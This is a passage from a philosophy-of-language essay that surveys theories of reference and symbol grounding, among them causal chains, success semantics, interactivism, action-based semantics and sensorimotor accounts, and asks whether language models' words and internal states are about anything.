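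Ostertag also points out that Kripke's chain depends on intentions. This objection is harder to answer because it concerns how a word passes from one user to the next. He accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could intend to refer, or if reference didn't require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### Words without a bearer

"Peano", "water" and "elm" are convenient examples because each word's history leads back to something in the world. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy think that words like "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" would lead back to concepts instead. What "here" and "us" refer to depends on where the speaker is and whom the speaker has in mind, so it's unclear what place a chatbot's "here" could refer to.

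Baggio and Murphy also describe John and James chasing each other. John chases athletically but unskilfully, and James chases skilfully but unathletically. Both descriptions are accurate, yet a single event can't be both skilful and unskilful. They take this to show that the descriptions depend more on human cognition than on the event.

Their own view is *internalist*, which means that they explain meaning by what goes on in the minds of speakers and hearers. They agree with the philosopher P. F. Strawson that people, not words, refer to things. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader exactly the same data, and they think the difference is in the reader, who suspects that Luke intended to refer to someone. But this explains how a reader tells the cases apart, not what makes them different. If a software fault had put the sentence on the phone at random, the reader would have suspected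 an intention and been wrong. So the difference, which she can be right or wrong about, isn't in her head.

Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. They think it obvious that such a model would have no philosophical significance, however fluent it became. Externalists should readily agree. Even if the trails spelled the same strings an ordinary model is trained on, externalism predicts that the ant-trained model's words wouldn't refer, because no one had used the trails to refer to anything.

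The objection about scope seems right. The historical account works best for names and for kinds of things, such as coconuts, but a model's use of "democracy" probably needs a different account.

The two sides disagree less about names than they appear to. Baggio and Murphy want to be able to call a chatbot's "Peano taught in Bologna" false, and not just false on some reader's interpretation. They suggest that a model's output is about whatever it would have been about if a person had written it. On this view, too, the output gets its subject matter from human speakers, but Baggio and Murphy don't call the relation reference.

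### Whether a word needs an intention

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* takes the point about intentions much further. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it's the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to have said something true. According to the paper, she said something false, because she meant the animal. The paper then extends the argument from ambiguous words to all words. Any string of letters could have had countless meanings, and "boot" has different ones in Canada and Britain, so something about the speaker must determine which convention applies.

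The necessary intention doesn't have to be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her intention consists in the animal concept having led her to speak. According to the paper, nothing in a language model could count as such an intention, because the model encodes "bat" as the same vector for both meanings.

That is true of the vector a model starts with, but each layer revises it based on the other words. Mandelkern and Linzen consider a similar case, "Kim won't eat the kiwi", and cite research on BERT, an earlier language model, in which the revised vectors for an ambiguous word clustered by sense. If a state from the "animal" cluster leads a model to write "bat", that state plays much of the role in the model that the concept plays in Sita. A sceptic can reply that the clusters only sort contexts in which people use the word, and have nothing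 to do with animals. But that reply requires a theory of what internal states are about, and the argument from intentions was supposed to show, without such a theory, that the words were meaningless.

Mandelkern and Linzen reject the idea that a speaker must intend to refer to whatever fits her beliefs, since Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. They find it more plausible that she must intend, at least implicitly, to use the word as her community does. Children seem able to do this before they can talk sensibly about communities or reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can.

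Koch makes things harder for himself by assuming that models have no mental states at all, and still argues that the names they produce refer. He points out that Kripke's condition has several readings:

- The speaker might need to intend to refer to a particular person, which requires her to know who that is.
- She might only need to intend to refer to whoever the others are referring to.
- She might need no such intention, as long as she doesn't intend to use the name *differently*.

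It is also unclear whether the condition applies only when she learns the name or every time she uses it. Kripke's wording favours the first reading.

The aardvark example fits the least demanding reading quite well, because the decision to give "Napoleon" a new bearer breaks the chain, and a system without intentions can't make that decision. Koch concludes that reference doesn't require any intention that models lack, and that a model inherits reference through what he calls a "reference-sustaining training mechanism". *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch, denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication but maintains that its outputs can still have meaning and truth-values.

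If a chain needed only the absence of a contrary intention, though, even words put together at random could refer. Suppose a machine cuts words out of newspapers, glues them together in random order, and one day produces "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Each clipping has a human history, and the machine has no plans to use "Peano" for anyone else. We could accept that the word on the page refers to Peano, but then it's unremarkable that a chatbot's words refer. Or we could deny it, and say what a chatbot has that the machine lacks. The obvious candidate is that a chatbot's choice of words depends on how people used them. It writes "Peano" in a discussion of the axioms of arithmetic because people did, whereas the machine was equally likely to glue down any other clipping.

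*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues against a related proposal, that a model's words have derived meaning because the model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and everything else about the text was the same. The model would have had the same weights and outputs, so the paper concludes that it isn't sensitive to intelligibility. This may defeat the proposal, but it doesn't count against externalism, because the case is a version of Twin Earth with models in place of people. The two models are identical inside, and if their words refer to different things, the difference comes from the people who wrote their training text.

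### Putnam's test for reference

Putnam discussed a machine of this kind in the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He adapted Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell from a conversation whether an unseen partner is a person or a machine. In Putnam's version, the interrogator judges whether the partner's words refer. Putnam denied that a machine's passing this test would show that it referred to anything.

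The machine can talk fluently about apples, but it has no eyes or hands and no program for using them. A person who sees an apple may say "There's an apple", and a person who says "I'll buy some apples" may then go to the shop. Putnam called the rules behind these transitions language entry rules and language exit rules. The machine has neither, so he saw no reason to regard its conversation as more than play with syntax. Two such machines could keep up a convincing conversation with each other forever, even if the rest of the world disappeared.

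Putnam also considered whether the machine might inherit reference from the people who made it. Its programmers had seen apples, so its words had some causal connection to apples. Putnam thought this connection was far too weak for reference, mainly because the machine was completely insensitive to whether apples still existed. Putnam, one of the founders of externalism, therefore made reference depend on perception and action as well as on the right external causes.

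Applied to each word separately, Putnam's reason would rule out words that people do use to refer. Peano died in 1932, and nobody's use of his name depends on his continued existence. Someone who can't recognise an elm can still refer to elms, though she has no rule that takes her from seeing one to using the word. For Putnam's two discussions to be consistent, the requirement has to apply to a speaker's language as a whole. She can borrow words for things she will never encounter if she has other words connected to what she perceives and does. Luke easily meets this condition, since he can find his phone and his classroom, but a text-only model has no words connected to perception and action in this way.

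Mandelkern and Linzen end with a case that supports the opposite view. Izzy has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and turns his brainwaves into messages. He gradually learns to use it about as well as anyone. They expect most people to accept that when Izzy writes about Peano, he refers to Peano. I would hesitate to deny it, but the case doesn't isolate the factor that matters. Izzy also writes "Get me out of here!", and presumably he wants to get out. The message might even get someone to open the door, which gives him something like an exit rule that works through other people. We may be willing to credit Izzy with reference because of what he wants and can bring about, and we would need a separate argument that a chatbot has wants and can bring things about.

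Putnam's machine also differs from a language model in how it got its words. He imagined programmers writing the machine's rules, whereas a model's weights depend on what huge numbers of people wrote about apples. That connection is much richer than the one Putnam dismissed, but it ends with training, and there is still no connection from the model's words back to apples unless we count what its readers do, such as buying some for a recipe.

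### From words to internal states

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument concerns the words a model produces, which could refer to coconuts without anything inside the model doing so. The coconut pattern isn't a word, and no speaker ever used it to refer to anything or passed it on. It didn't exist until training produced it. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this gap by arguing from the content of internal states to the meaning of the output.

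Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that words can inherit reference but objects that this doesn't explain how anything inside a model uses that reference. He proposes the *referential profile*, a structured set of ways of using an expression, drawing inferences from it, correcting mistakes about it and distinguishing its referent from other things. "Paris" has different profiles in a discussion of capitals, in a discussion of the Louvre, and when the next word is "Texas".

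In a language model, Rhee argues, these profiles are spread over many weights and activations, and the context determines which of them is active. In a simplified model, each possible next token v receives the score

z(v) = h · e(v) + b(v)

where h is the model's internal state at that point, e(v) is a vector for the token and b(v) is a fixed adjustment. The product of h and e(v) is large when the two vectors line up. After "Paris is the capital of", h should line up with the vector for "France", and after a mention of Paris, Texas, it should favour something else. The training error changes with each score at the rate

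p(v | h) − 1 for the token that actually came next, and p(v | h) for every other token

so each step of training pushes the correct token's score up and all the others down. Over many passages, this teaches the model to separate the contexts in which people talk about the French city from those in which they talk about the Texan one. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference, which they owe entirely to human language.

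Profiles plausibly explain how a model uses names competently, but competence is neither necessary for reference nor enough to determine it. Luke refers to Peano though he has almost no profile for the name. A model trained on Twin Earth could have exactly our model's profile for "water", but its word would refer to XYZ rather than H2O. So a profile alone doesn't make an internal state be about the city of Paris rather than about how people use the word "Paris".

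We could extend reference from a model's words to its internal states by adding the principle that a state controlling the use of a word is about whatever the word refers to. The coconut pattern would then be about coconuts because it controls the use of "coconut". But the same pattern may also affect the use of "milk", "palm" and "oil", and some states may have no corresponding word. To apply the principle, we would have to know which of a state's effects count as using the word, and that depends on what the state leads the model to do.

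## Meaning as the actions a state leads to

Suppose researchers find a second pattern in the model that appears with "coconut" as reliably as the first, but no later part of the network takes it as input. When they delete it, every output stays the same. The pattern carried information about coconuts, but we usually say that a state is about something in order to explain behaviour. For example, we say that a man climbed a palm because he thought there were coconuts at the top. A state that doesn't affect what a system does can't help explain its behaviour, so it's hard to see what we would gain by saying the second pattern was about coconuts.

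This is probably the best argument for starting from action. It shows that a state needs effects to have content, but not that the effects determine *which* content it has. Pezzulo's *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation* (2011) gives an evolutionary argument for this second claim. Brains evolved ways of predicting the results of their own movements because this helped them control those movements. Animals later ran the same predictions without moving, to plan and reason. If so, the earliest contents were about what would happen if the animal did something, and descriptions of the world developed from them.

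An action theory can't pair each state with a single action. Pezzulo points out that the belief that a cup of wine is half full might lead someone to drink from it, buy more wine or use the cup as a paperweight. The theory has to explain what ties such different actions to one belief.

### Success semantics

In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Frank Ramsey described a chicken that stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey thought we could call this avoidance a belief that they are poisonous. He didn't extend this account to beliefs that people express in words. For those, he assumed that names mean objects, although he also thought that the importance of any belief lay in its causes and especially its effects.

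In 1990, J. T. Whyte applied the idea to all beliefs. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes his definition, which amounts to this:

B has the truth condition p when, for any desire D, if B and D together would cause action A, then p guarantees that A fulfils D

*Success semantics* is the view that a belief's truth condition is the condition under which the actions it causes succeed. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, gives the example of someone who believes there is water in a flask. She drinks from it if she is thirsty, but would empty it over a campfire if she wanted to put the fire out. Both actions get her what she wants if there is water in the flask, so that is what she believes. If the flask is empty, she stays thirsty and her belief is false.

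Millikan also ties content to success, but she counts the past successes that explain why a sign persists, while Whyte counts what the belief would lead to now. His theory could therefore give content to the beliefs of a duplicate with no history, if the duplicate had desires.

Simon Blackburn objected that a true belief guarantees nothing by itself, because other false beliefs may misdirect the action. Someone may be right that the cookies are in the cupboard and still not get any, because she is wrong about where the cupboard is. The standard reply, as Nanay sets it out, is to compare many actions:

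B₁, B₂ and B₃ are true → A₁ succeeds

B₁, B₄ and B₅ are true → A₂ succeeds

B₁, B₆ and B₇ are true → A₃ succeeds

The content of B₁ is whatever it contributes to all three. The method resembles working out the price of an apple from grocery bills. One bill for apples and pears isn't enough, but several bills with different mixtures may be. This seems a good reply for people, who combine each belief with many others. It helps less for a creature that always uses the same few beliefs together.

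The action could also fail because the cupboard is locked, even if all the beliefs behind it are true. Whyte answered that the agent also believes nothing will get in her way, and that this belief is false. Nanay finds this unconvincing. People often try things that they aren't sure will work, so acting requires at most that they don't believe there is an obstacle. Defining the extra belief as whatever it takes to guarantee success would make the guarantee true by definition.

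González de Prado Salas thinks this last objection is too hasty, because we could still compare actions to isolate the content of the other beliefs. He is more worried about obstacles that several actions share. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling might cook pasta in it or use it to set a thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta spoils only the cooking, and salty water spoils only the measurement, so neither "the pasta is fresh" nor "the water is unsalted" is part of the belief's content. But very low air pressure spoils both, so we can't tell from these two actions whether the belief is that the water is boiling or that it is boiling at normal pressure. Other actions would distinguish the two, but they might share some further obstacle. The problem is worst for creatures that can do only a few kinds of thing, such as the chicken in the theory's first example.

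Nanay therefore limits the theory to the states that directly guide an action. To pick up an apple, you have to represent its position, size and weight. Getting these right doesn't guarantee success, since the apple might explode, but it makes success more likely whatever else you believe. He argues that these states aren't beliefs. People who throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift their view to the left miss at first and then adapt. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. As they readjust, their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same, but the state that guides the throw changes.

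This avoids both objections, but the states it covers have very little content. Nanay imagines Judy slapping Archibald Leach, better known as Cary Grant. The state that guides her hand represents the position of his face and its distance from her hand, but not who he is, so it is the same state whichever name she has in mind. If success semantics works only for such states, it can't explain how anyone thinks about Peano rather than Gödel.

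### Interactivism

According to *interactivism*, the theory of the psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard, a state represents the interactions that it indicates are possible. In *The Interactivist Model*, he treats representation as a kind of function that emerges from processes.

A frog's visual system may settle into one state in some surroundings and a different state in others. The frog only needs to have learned or inherited that, when the first state occurs, it can flick its tongue in a certain way and eat. Neither state has to describe the surroundings. There will usually be a fly in front of the frog when the first state occurs, but "fly" is our description. The content of that state is that flicking and eating are possible here, and this content is false if the frog flicks its tongue and gets nothing to eat.

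Bickhard's interactivism requires that a system be able to detect its own errors. On a theory based on selection history, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake, but only a biologist who knows about the frog's ancestors may be able to tell. On interactivism, the frog itself can detect the mistake, because what it anticipated doesn't happen. This is an advantage if we want misrepresentation to help explain learning, since a frog can't correct an error it has no way to detect.

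However, an interaction can go as anticipated and still harm the organism. The notes to a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 109 Mark Bickhard* (2021), describe an anticipated interaction as true if carrying it out helps the organism maintain the physical exchange with the world that keeps it alive. If the frog eats a fly containing a slow poison, the tongue flick and the meal go exactly as anticipated, but they harm the frog. The frog's state was correct if error means a failure the frog can detect, but wrong if error means a failure to help the frog survive, and in that case the frog may never find out.

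Interactivism is also hard to apply to facts that have little to do with action. A person who believes that Peano died in 1932 can answer a quiz question or correct an encyclopedia, but these are interactions with people and books, and the belief seems to be about Peano.

### A rule against borrowed meaning

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi wanted to answer Harnad's question about how an artificial agent's symbols could get meanings of their own. They began with a rule for what would count as an answer. Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), call it the *zero semantic commitment condition*, or Z condition:

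- The agent can't start with any semantic resources already installed.
- Nobody who already has semantic abilities can supply them from outside.
- The agent can have other resources, such as sensors, memory and computing power.

Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposals and concluded that all of them broke the rule. Harnad, for example, wanted neural networks to find the features shared by images of the same kind of thing, and to attach names to the resulting categories. Taddeo and Floridi imagine a robot called PERC that does this with a camera, and ask where it would get a category like "quadruped animal". If people train the network on examples they have chosen, the category comes from them. If the network finds groups in the data on its own, its designers still have to give it biases and check whether the groups make sense.

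The objection to chosen examples is fair, given the rule, but the objection to biases is harsher. Any system that learns must tend to group things one way rather than another, and that tendency needn't be about anything. This matters for their own proposal, which also gives the agent a way of learning.

### The two-machine agent

Taddeo and Floridi's *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007) proposes *action-based semantics*, the view that an artificial agent's first meanings are the internal states tied to its own actions. Their example is FOTOC, a robot that moves around a laboratory. When FOTOC turns left, it enters a particular internal state, and a symbol attached to that state becomes a name for turning left.

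FOTOC consists of two machines. The first deals with the environment, and each interaction e puts it into a state S. The second receives this state and attaches a symbol to it:

S = f(e)

Sym = g(S) = g(f(e))

The function f depends on the first machine's hardware, which may not register every difference. Turns of 15° and 30° might both produce the state S_left, and any dark place produces S_dark, however dark it is. The second machine then reads the state, usually in even less detail, and checks its memory for a match. If it finds one, it reuses the stored symbol. If not, it stores the state with an unused symbol, say K. Once K is stored with S_left, every left turn produces K. If the second machine can't distinguish S_left from S_right, K is a name for turning in general.

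None of these steps requires the agent to interpret anything. The choice of K is arbitrary, and the hardware determines which states count as similar. Taddeo and Floridi conclude that FOTOC satisfies the Z condition.

They stress that the meaning comes from the action FOTOC performs, not from its goal. FOTOC might turn left to avoid a chair, but K would name turning left, not avoiding chairs. K would mean the same if FOTOC had turned at random or by mistake. They exclude purposes because a purpose might bring in meaning from outside. They also use this to distinguish their view from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is its use. When Wittgenstein's bricklayer calls "slab", he wants his assistant to bring one, and the word works because they share a practice, whereas FOTOC has its first meanings before it communicates with anyone.

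The second machine also has to learn to use the same symbol for the same state. Taddeo and Floridi suppose that early agents attach symbols to states haphazardly. They then appeal to Hebb's rule, which says that a connection between two neurons gets stronger when one repeatedly helps make the other fire. If S_left happens to occur with K more often than with other symbols, the link to K strengthens, which makes K more likely the next time S_left occurs, until the pairing is stable.

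Taddeo and Floridi use a method of artificial evolution to answer a possible objection, that whoever gave the agents Hebb's rule has told them what to learn. In this method, agents compete for energy in their own part of an environment. In some places, agents that form stable pairings get more energy, so they survive and reproduce. No programmer or teacher has to judge their symbols. This answer is more convincing for a natural environment than for a computer simulation, where someone has to decide what gives agents energy.

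Selection also explains how the agents come to share symbols. Suppose one agent produces a symbol when a predator attacks, and another hears it and hides. Hearers that hide are more likely to survive, and they learn to link the symbol to their own state for hiding. Some agents distinguish three kinds of predator while others use one symbol for all three, and evolution favours whatever level of detail helps them survive. Taddeo and Floridi present this as one way it could happen, not as an experimental result, so it can show at most that grounding under their rule is possible.

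### Goals and mistakes

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that the proposal fails its own test. Taddeo and Floridi use sunflowers, which turn towards the sun, as an example of behaviour that needs no semantic resources. Müller argues that without goals, FOTOC is like the sunflower. It moves and its states change, but it isn't trying to do anything, so none of its symbols can be right or wrong. If it does have goals, it can succeed or fail, but then the standard for success was built in or supplied from outside, which is the reason Taddeo and Floridi gave for rejecting other robots.

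The first half of this dilemma seems right. Suppose FOTOC's wheels slip on a wet floor, and it enters S_left without turning. We would like to say K is now false, but if the state means whatever interaction produced it, K means "turning left or slipping", which is true. This is the disjunction problem that Dretske faced. Taddeo and Floridi can't appeal to what FOTOC was trying to do, because they have excluded its goals.

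The second half depends on how we read the Z condition. Müller himself says that plants have goals without having any semantics, so a goal need not be a semantic resource. Taddeo and Floridi could therefore use survival as the standard for correct pairings, and they already write about "right" associations and successful use in their account of evolution. But they would then have to reconsider the robots they rejected. They would also have a different theory, teleosemantics, in which a pairing is wrong because of what selection favoured. This would bring back the purposes they wanted to exclude.

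Critics have also objected that the link between symbols and states is too loose. Since the hardware determines what counts as the same state, K could stand for left turns, all turns or all movement, and none of these groupings would be a mistake. It is also unclear why FOTOC needs K. The second machine is supposed to be able to affect the first, but Taddeo and Floridi don't describe anything FOTOC does differently because it has the symbol. Without K, FOTOC might drive around the laboratory as before. K would then be like the pattern that researchers could delete without changing the model's output, and the best argument for starting from action would count against K.

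This happens because action-based semantics reverses the direction of success semantics. The flask belief gets its content from the actions it causes, whereas S_left gets its content from the action that caused it. S_dark doesn't even need an action in the ordinary sense, because FOTOC enters that state by detecting darkness. Despite its name, action-based semantics is closer to an informational theory of meaning in which the information is about the agent's own interactions. The symbols change behaviour once agents warn each other about predators, but Taddeo and Floridi insist that they already have their meanings by then.

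### A system that can only write

A text-only model can only emit tokens. On action-based semantics, when it writes "coconut" and that token becomes part of its input, the resulting state would be about writing "coconut" rather than about the fruit. Even this limited content would probably break the Z condition, because if PERC's chosen examples count as outside help, the human writing that the model learned from must count too.

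On an interactivist view, the coconut pattern would indicate what the model can write next and what is likely to follow. It might indicate that "milk" is a possible continuation, or that a question about opening the shell would get a certain kind of reply. These contents are about text and conversation. It is less clear whether the model could detect an error in them. The algorithm that corrects its predictions during pre-training isn't part of the model. If a user writes "That's wrong" and the model changes its answer, that comes closer to what Bickhard requires, although the model has failed in an exchange with a person rather than in an attempt to open a coconut.

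Under success semantics, what the coconut pattern is about depends on what the model desires. As in the dispute over what training selects for, the pattern would be about text if the model's goal were accurate prediction, and about what people approve of if its goal were approval. But neither goal counts as a desire in Whyte's sense without further argument, and his definition does not apply to a system without desires, because such a system has no successes.

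We could use the reader's desires instead. Suppose a reader asks how to open a coconut, and the model tells her to tap it around the middle with the back of a heavy knife. Whether she gets what she wants depends on whether coconuts crack when tapped this way, so the state that produced the advice might have content about coconuts. But she has the desire and does the tapping, so the model's state would have this content only because someone else acted on its output. That is hard to reconcile with meaning that needs no outside interpreter.

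The problem of shared obstacles also arises here. The model can write recipes, translations, and warnings about falling coconuts, and comparing them would remove many conditions from the content of the coconut pattern. But all of this writing would fail if readers took "coconut" to mean pineapples, so comparing the model's successes can't separate a state about coconuts from one about what readers call "coconuts". A person can pick up a coconut and crack it without using the word, which gives her the extra action that the comparison needs.

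## Meaning tied to perception and movement

Several theories trace meaning to perception and movement. They make different claims, though people often treat them as one view, that thought is "embodied". Harnad claims that a speaker has to learn some words by sorting things with her senses before definitions can teach her the rest. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou claims that thinking about a thing partly re-runs the brain activity of perceiving it. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, a psychologist and a philosopher, claim that perceiving is the skill of knowing how sensory input changes as one moves. Someone could accept Harnad's claim and reject the other two. Those two are also hard to combine, because Barsalou builds thought out of stored pieces of perception, while O'Regan and Noë deny that seeing depends on an internal copy of the scene.

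### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad started from two things people can do with horses. They can *discriminate* between horses, which means judging whether two look the same and how similar they are. They can also *identify* horses, which means using the name "horse" for all of them but not for mules or donkeys.

Harnad proposed that discrimination uses *iconic representations*, which are analog copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses. The system lays one copy over another and registers how much they differ, without identifying what either shows. He argued that icons are no use for identification because there are too many and they blend into one another. The icon of a horse seen from behind may be closer to a mule's icon than to the icon of a horse seen from the side. Identification needs a *categorical representation*, an icon filtered down to the features that reliably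 separate horses from whatever they might be confused with. People learn most of these features from experience, and the name "horse" then attaches to the categorical representation.

Other words can get their meaning from definitions. If "horse" and "stripes" are each connected to a categorical representation, "zebra" can be defined as "horse with stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. Harnad says that "zebra" inherits its grounding. He argued that some set of words must be grounded directly in the senses, but didn't insist that "horse" be one of them.

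Harnad and others have since used dictionaries to estimate how big that set is. If a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big", a learner has to learn one of them some other way, and the same is true of any longer circle of definitions. A *minimal grounding set* is the smallest set of words that breaks all the circles. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad estimates that it contains perhaps as few as 1,000 content words, among those that children learn earliest.

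Harnad's account is plausible for "zebra" but less so for Putnam's example, "elm". Someone who can define an elm only as a kind of large tree may have grounded every word of that definition, but the definition still doesn't distinguish elms from other large trees. Harnad's account would need something like Putnam's idea that speakers defer to experts.

### Conversation and the robot test

Harnad calls Turing's conversation test T2. His own test, T3, requires a robot that is indistinguishable from an ordinary person both in conversation and in how it deals with the things it talks about. A machine might pass T2 using only words, but to pass T3 it would also have to be able to find a horse, feed it and get out of its way.

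In 1990 Harnad wrote almost entirely about the senses. He set motor skills aside in a footnote, assuming that his account would extend to them. By 2025 he regarded the motor side as critical. He now thinks learners acquire a category by trial and error. They act on a thing, find out whether the action was right, and gradually learn to detect the features that matter. After that, he thinks, learning which word other people use for the category is trivial.

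Harnad classes language models as T2 systems and denies that they have grounding of either kind. He argues that they can't learn categories directly, because they have no senses or limbs, and can't learn them from definitions, because a definition only helps someone for whom its words are already grounded. For a text-only model, the words in "horse with stripes" are as ungrounded as the word they define. More text wouldn't help, in his view, and he wrote in 1990 that the learner with the Chinese dictionary would be no better off with the whole of Chinese literature. He says models do well in conversation because they recombine what people with grounded words have written, which he calls cheating with "a superhuman database of crib notes".

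His account implies that people can learn new words from an ungrounded model, because the words in a definition need to be grounded only for the learner. A child who knows horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a chatbot, just as she can from a printed dictionary.

The charge of cheating is mainly about evidence. If a machine can pass T2 by drawing on other people's sentences, passing is a poor sign that it has those people's abilities. But a student who copies her chemistry answers from crib notes has still written about chemistry. To show that nothing in a language model is about coconuts, Harnad needs the stronger claim that content comes only from learning through the senses. Those who think content can also come from selection history or inherited reference reject that claim, and his observations about how models pass T2 don't settle whether it is true.

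### Concepts that re-run perception

Harnad kept names and sensory representations separate but linked. In *Perceptual symbol systems*, Barsalou (1999) argues that the separation is unnecessary. Suppose the mind had a symbol for dogs, in a code unlike that of perception, and this symbol got its meaning from a link to memories of how dogs look and sound. The mind could use those memories alone to recognise dogs and think about them, so the symbol would be redundant.

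In Barsalou's theory, attention picks out components of an experience, such as a colour or a cat's purr, and the brain stores the pattern of activity that goes with each. Later it partly reactivates the same sensory areas. Memories of one component gather into a *simulator*, which can simulate any number of purrs. Other simulators represent bodily movements, such as lifting and running, and inner states, such as hunger. Abstract concepts combine physical events with inner ones. Barsalou calls these symbols *modal* because they occur in the systems that perception uses. An *amodal* symbol has its own code and is arbitrary in the way the word "chair" is, since the word doesn't resemble a chair.

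Barsalou cites findings that damage to the visual system disrupts people's knowledge of birds and other things that they know mainly by sight. This is good evidence that visual areas contribute to the concept of a bird. It is weaker evidence that the concept contains nothing amodal, since damage to one contributor could spoil the whole. (Experiments on language and the body bear on this too.)

He also counted many neural networks as amodal. Their weights start out random, and different starting weights lead to different internal states for the same input, so the relation between state and input is arbitrary. The exception is a network that uses the same units for perceiving and for thinking. A text-only model has no perceptual states to reactivate, but a model also trained on pictures might partly qualify as an exception if reading "coconut" reactivated the states it uses for photographs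 of coconuts.

Barsalou's theory, though, is mostly about vehicles, in the sense used earlier. It describes the form a concept takes in the brain and where the brain stores it. A modal symbol and an amodal one could both be about dogs, so something other than their form must make them about dogs.

### Seeing as a skill

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, ask us to imagine engineers steering an unmanned vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster scrambles the control cable. The lights and dials no longer make sense, and nobody knows what the levers do. The engineers can relearn the controls by moving the levers one at a time and watching how the panel changes. They suggest that the brain is in a similar position. Signals from the eye and the ear are both nerve activity, and nothing in either signal alone marks it as sight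 or sound.

The senses differ in how their input changes with movement. Blinking interrupts visual input but not sound. Walking forwards makes the image on the retina expand. Turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. O'Regan and Noë call these regularities *sensorimotor contingencies*. These examples depend on the sense organ, while others depend on the object.

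A coin shows how the second kind works. Stand it on its edge and look at it from some way off, at an angle θ from face-on. Its image is an ellipse, and

width ÷ height = cos θ

From 60°, the coin's image is half as wide as it is tall. An oval token that really is half as wide as it is tall gives the same image when seen face-on, so a viewer can't tell the two apart at a single glance. The viewer can tell them apart by moving, because their images change differently. If the viewer walks 30° around each of them, in the direction that leads towards the coin's face, the coin's image widens to 0.87 of its height. The token's image narrows to 0.5 × cos 30°, or 0.43, of its height, because the viewer has moved away from its face.

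O'Regan and Noë propose that a thing's visual shape is the whole set of distortions its image would undergo as the thing or the viewer moved, and that the brain extracts laws from this set. People know these laws in practice. Hardly anyone could state the cosine rule, but everyone notices something odd when new glasses disturb it. Perception depends on what one could do next as well as on what one sees now. Part of seeing a pitcher rather than a bottle is being ready for the handle to disappear behind the body as the pitcher turns.

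These laws don't depend on how the brain encodes its input. If the eye moves along a very long straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, so the brain's response doesn't change. This would be true even if someone had scrambled the optic nerve at random. Because the regularity comes from the straightness of the line, it is a much better candidate for a connection with the world than a link between a word and a stored image.

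However, the theory was meant to explain visual experience, not what words or concepts refer to. It works best for properties like shape and size, and less well for what kind of thing an object is, since a good wax coconut looks just like a real one from every side. The theory also relies on the notion of purpose. O'Regan and Noë describe a missile guidance system that tracks an aeroplane as the image shifts and shrinks with the missile's own turns and changes of speed. They are willing to say that the system has mastered the contingencies of tracking, but only relative to what it is for. In a fairground ride, the same device would need to lunge about frighteningly, so it would have to master different laws.

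### Watching and intervening

Suppose the engineers had only a recording of the panel, made while someone else worked the levers out of sight. They might become very good at predicting which light would come on next, but they could never try a lever to see what it did. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generating meaning* that generative AI is in much the same position.

They start from a similarity. A language model is a generative model, which means that it has learned to produce the kind of data it was trained on. On the theory of *active inference*, which several of them helped to develop, brains are generative models too. An organism predicts its sensory input, and when the prediction fails it can either revise the prediction or act so as to bring the input into line. The difference is in what the models are for. An organism's model has to capture and control the sensory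 results of its own actions, and each action puts the model to the test. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this testing is essential to genuine understanding, and that models which learn passively lack it. (They also stress that the actions keep the organism alive, a condition that enactive theories develop.)

Watching and intervening can give different answers. Someone who only ever watches a whistling kettle will learn that the whistle and boiling water go together:

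P(boiling | the kettle whistles) is high

P(boiling | I blow into the whistle) is no higher than before

Observation alone may not show whether a kettle's whistle causes the boiling or is only a sign of it, but a child who blows into the whistle soon finds out.

But text contains reports of interventions as well as observations. People have written about what happened when they left out the yeast or tapped a coconut with a knife, and a model can learn the results without doing the experiments. However, it can't choose an experiment during pre-training to settle its own uncertainty. This is a handicap, though less of one for a model whose training includes running its own programs.

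Pezzulo and colleagues' conclusion is also about understanding, which requires more than content. A passive learner might have states about kettles but know less about them. We could extend their argument to content by saying that a learner who always meets the whistle and the boiling together has a single state that is no more about one than the other, and that being able to produce one without the other separates the two. This would make action useful against the disjunction problem. It wouldn't show that each learner has to act, because someone who only watches could separate the two by seeing a kettle boil with its whistle removed.

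### What the sensory state is about

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that sensorimotor grounding only links one internal state to another. This objection applies to all of these theories to some degree. If "horse" gets its meaning from a stored image, we still have to explain what makes the image about horses. Harnad had listed avoiding the symbol grounding problem as an advantage of neural networks, since they aren't symbol systems. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) points out that several authors have since recognised that the problem isn't confined to symbols.

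Harnad conceded part of this in advance. He wrote that an icon no more means its object than the image in a camera does, and that even a categorical representation means nothing until its name can combine with others into statements. He answered that the connection to horses is causal. It runs from the horse, through the light that reaches the learner's eye, to the changes that her past dealings with horses have left in her. He thought that once a system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, its behaviour fixes what they mean without an interpreter.

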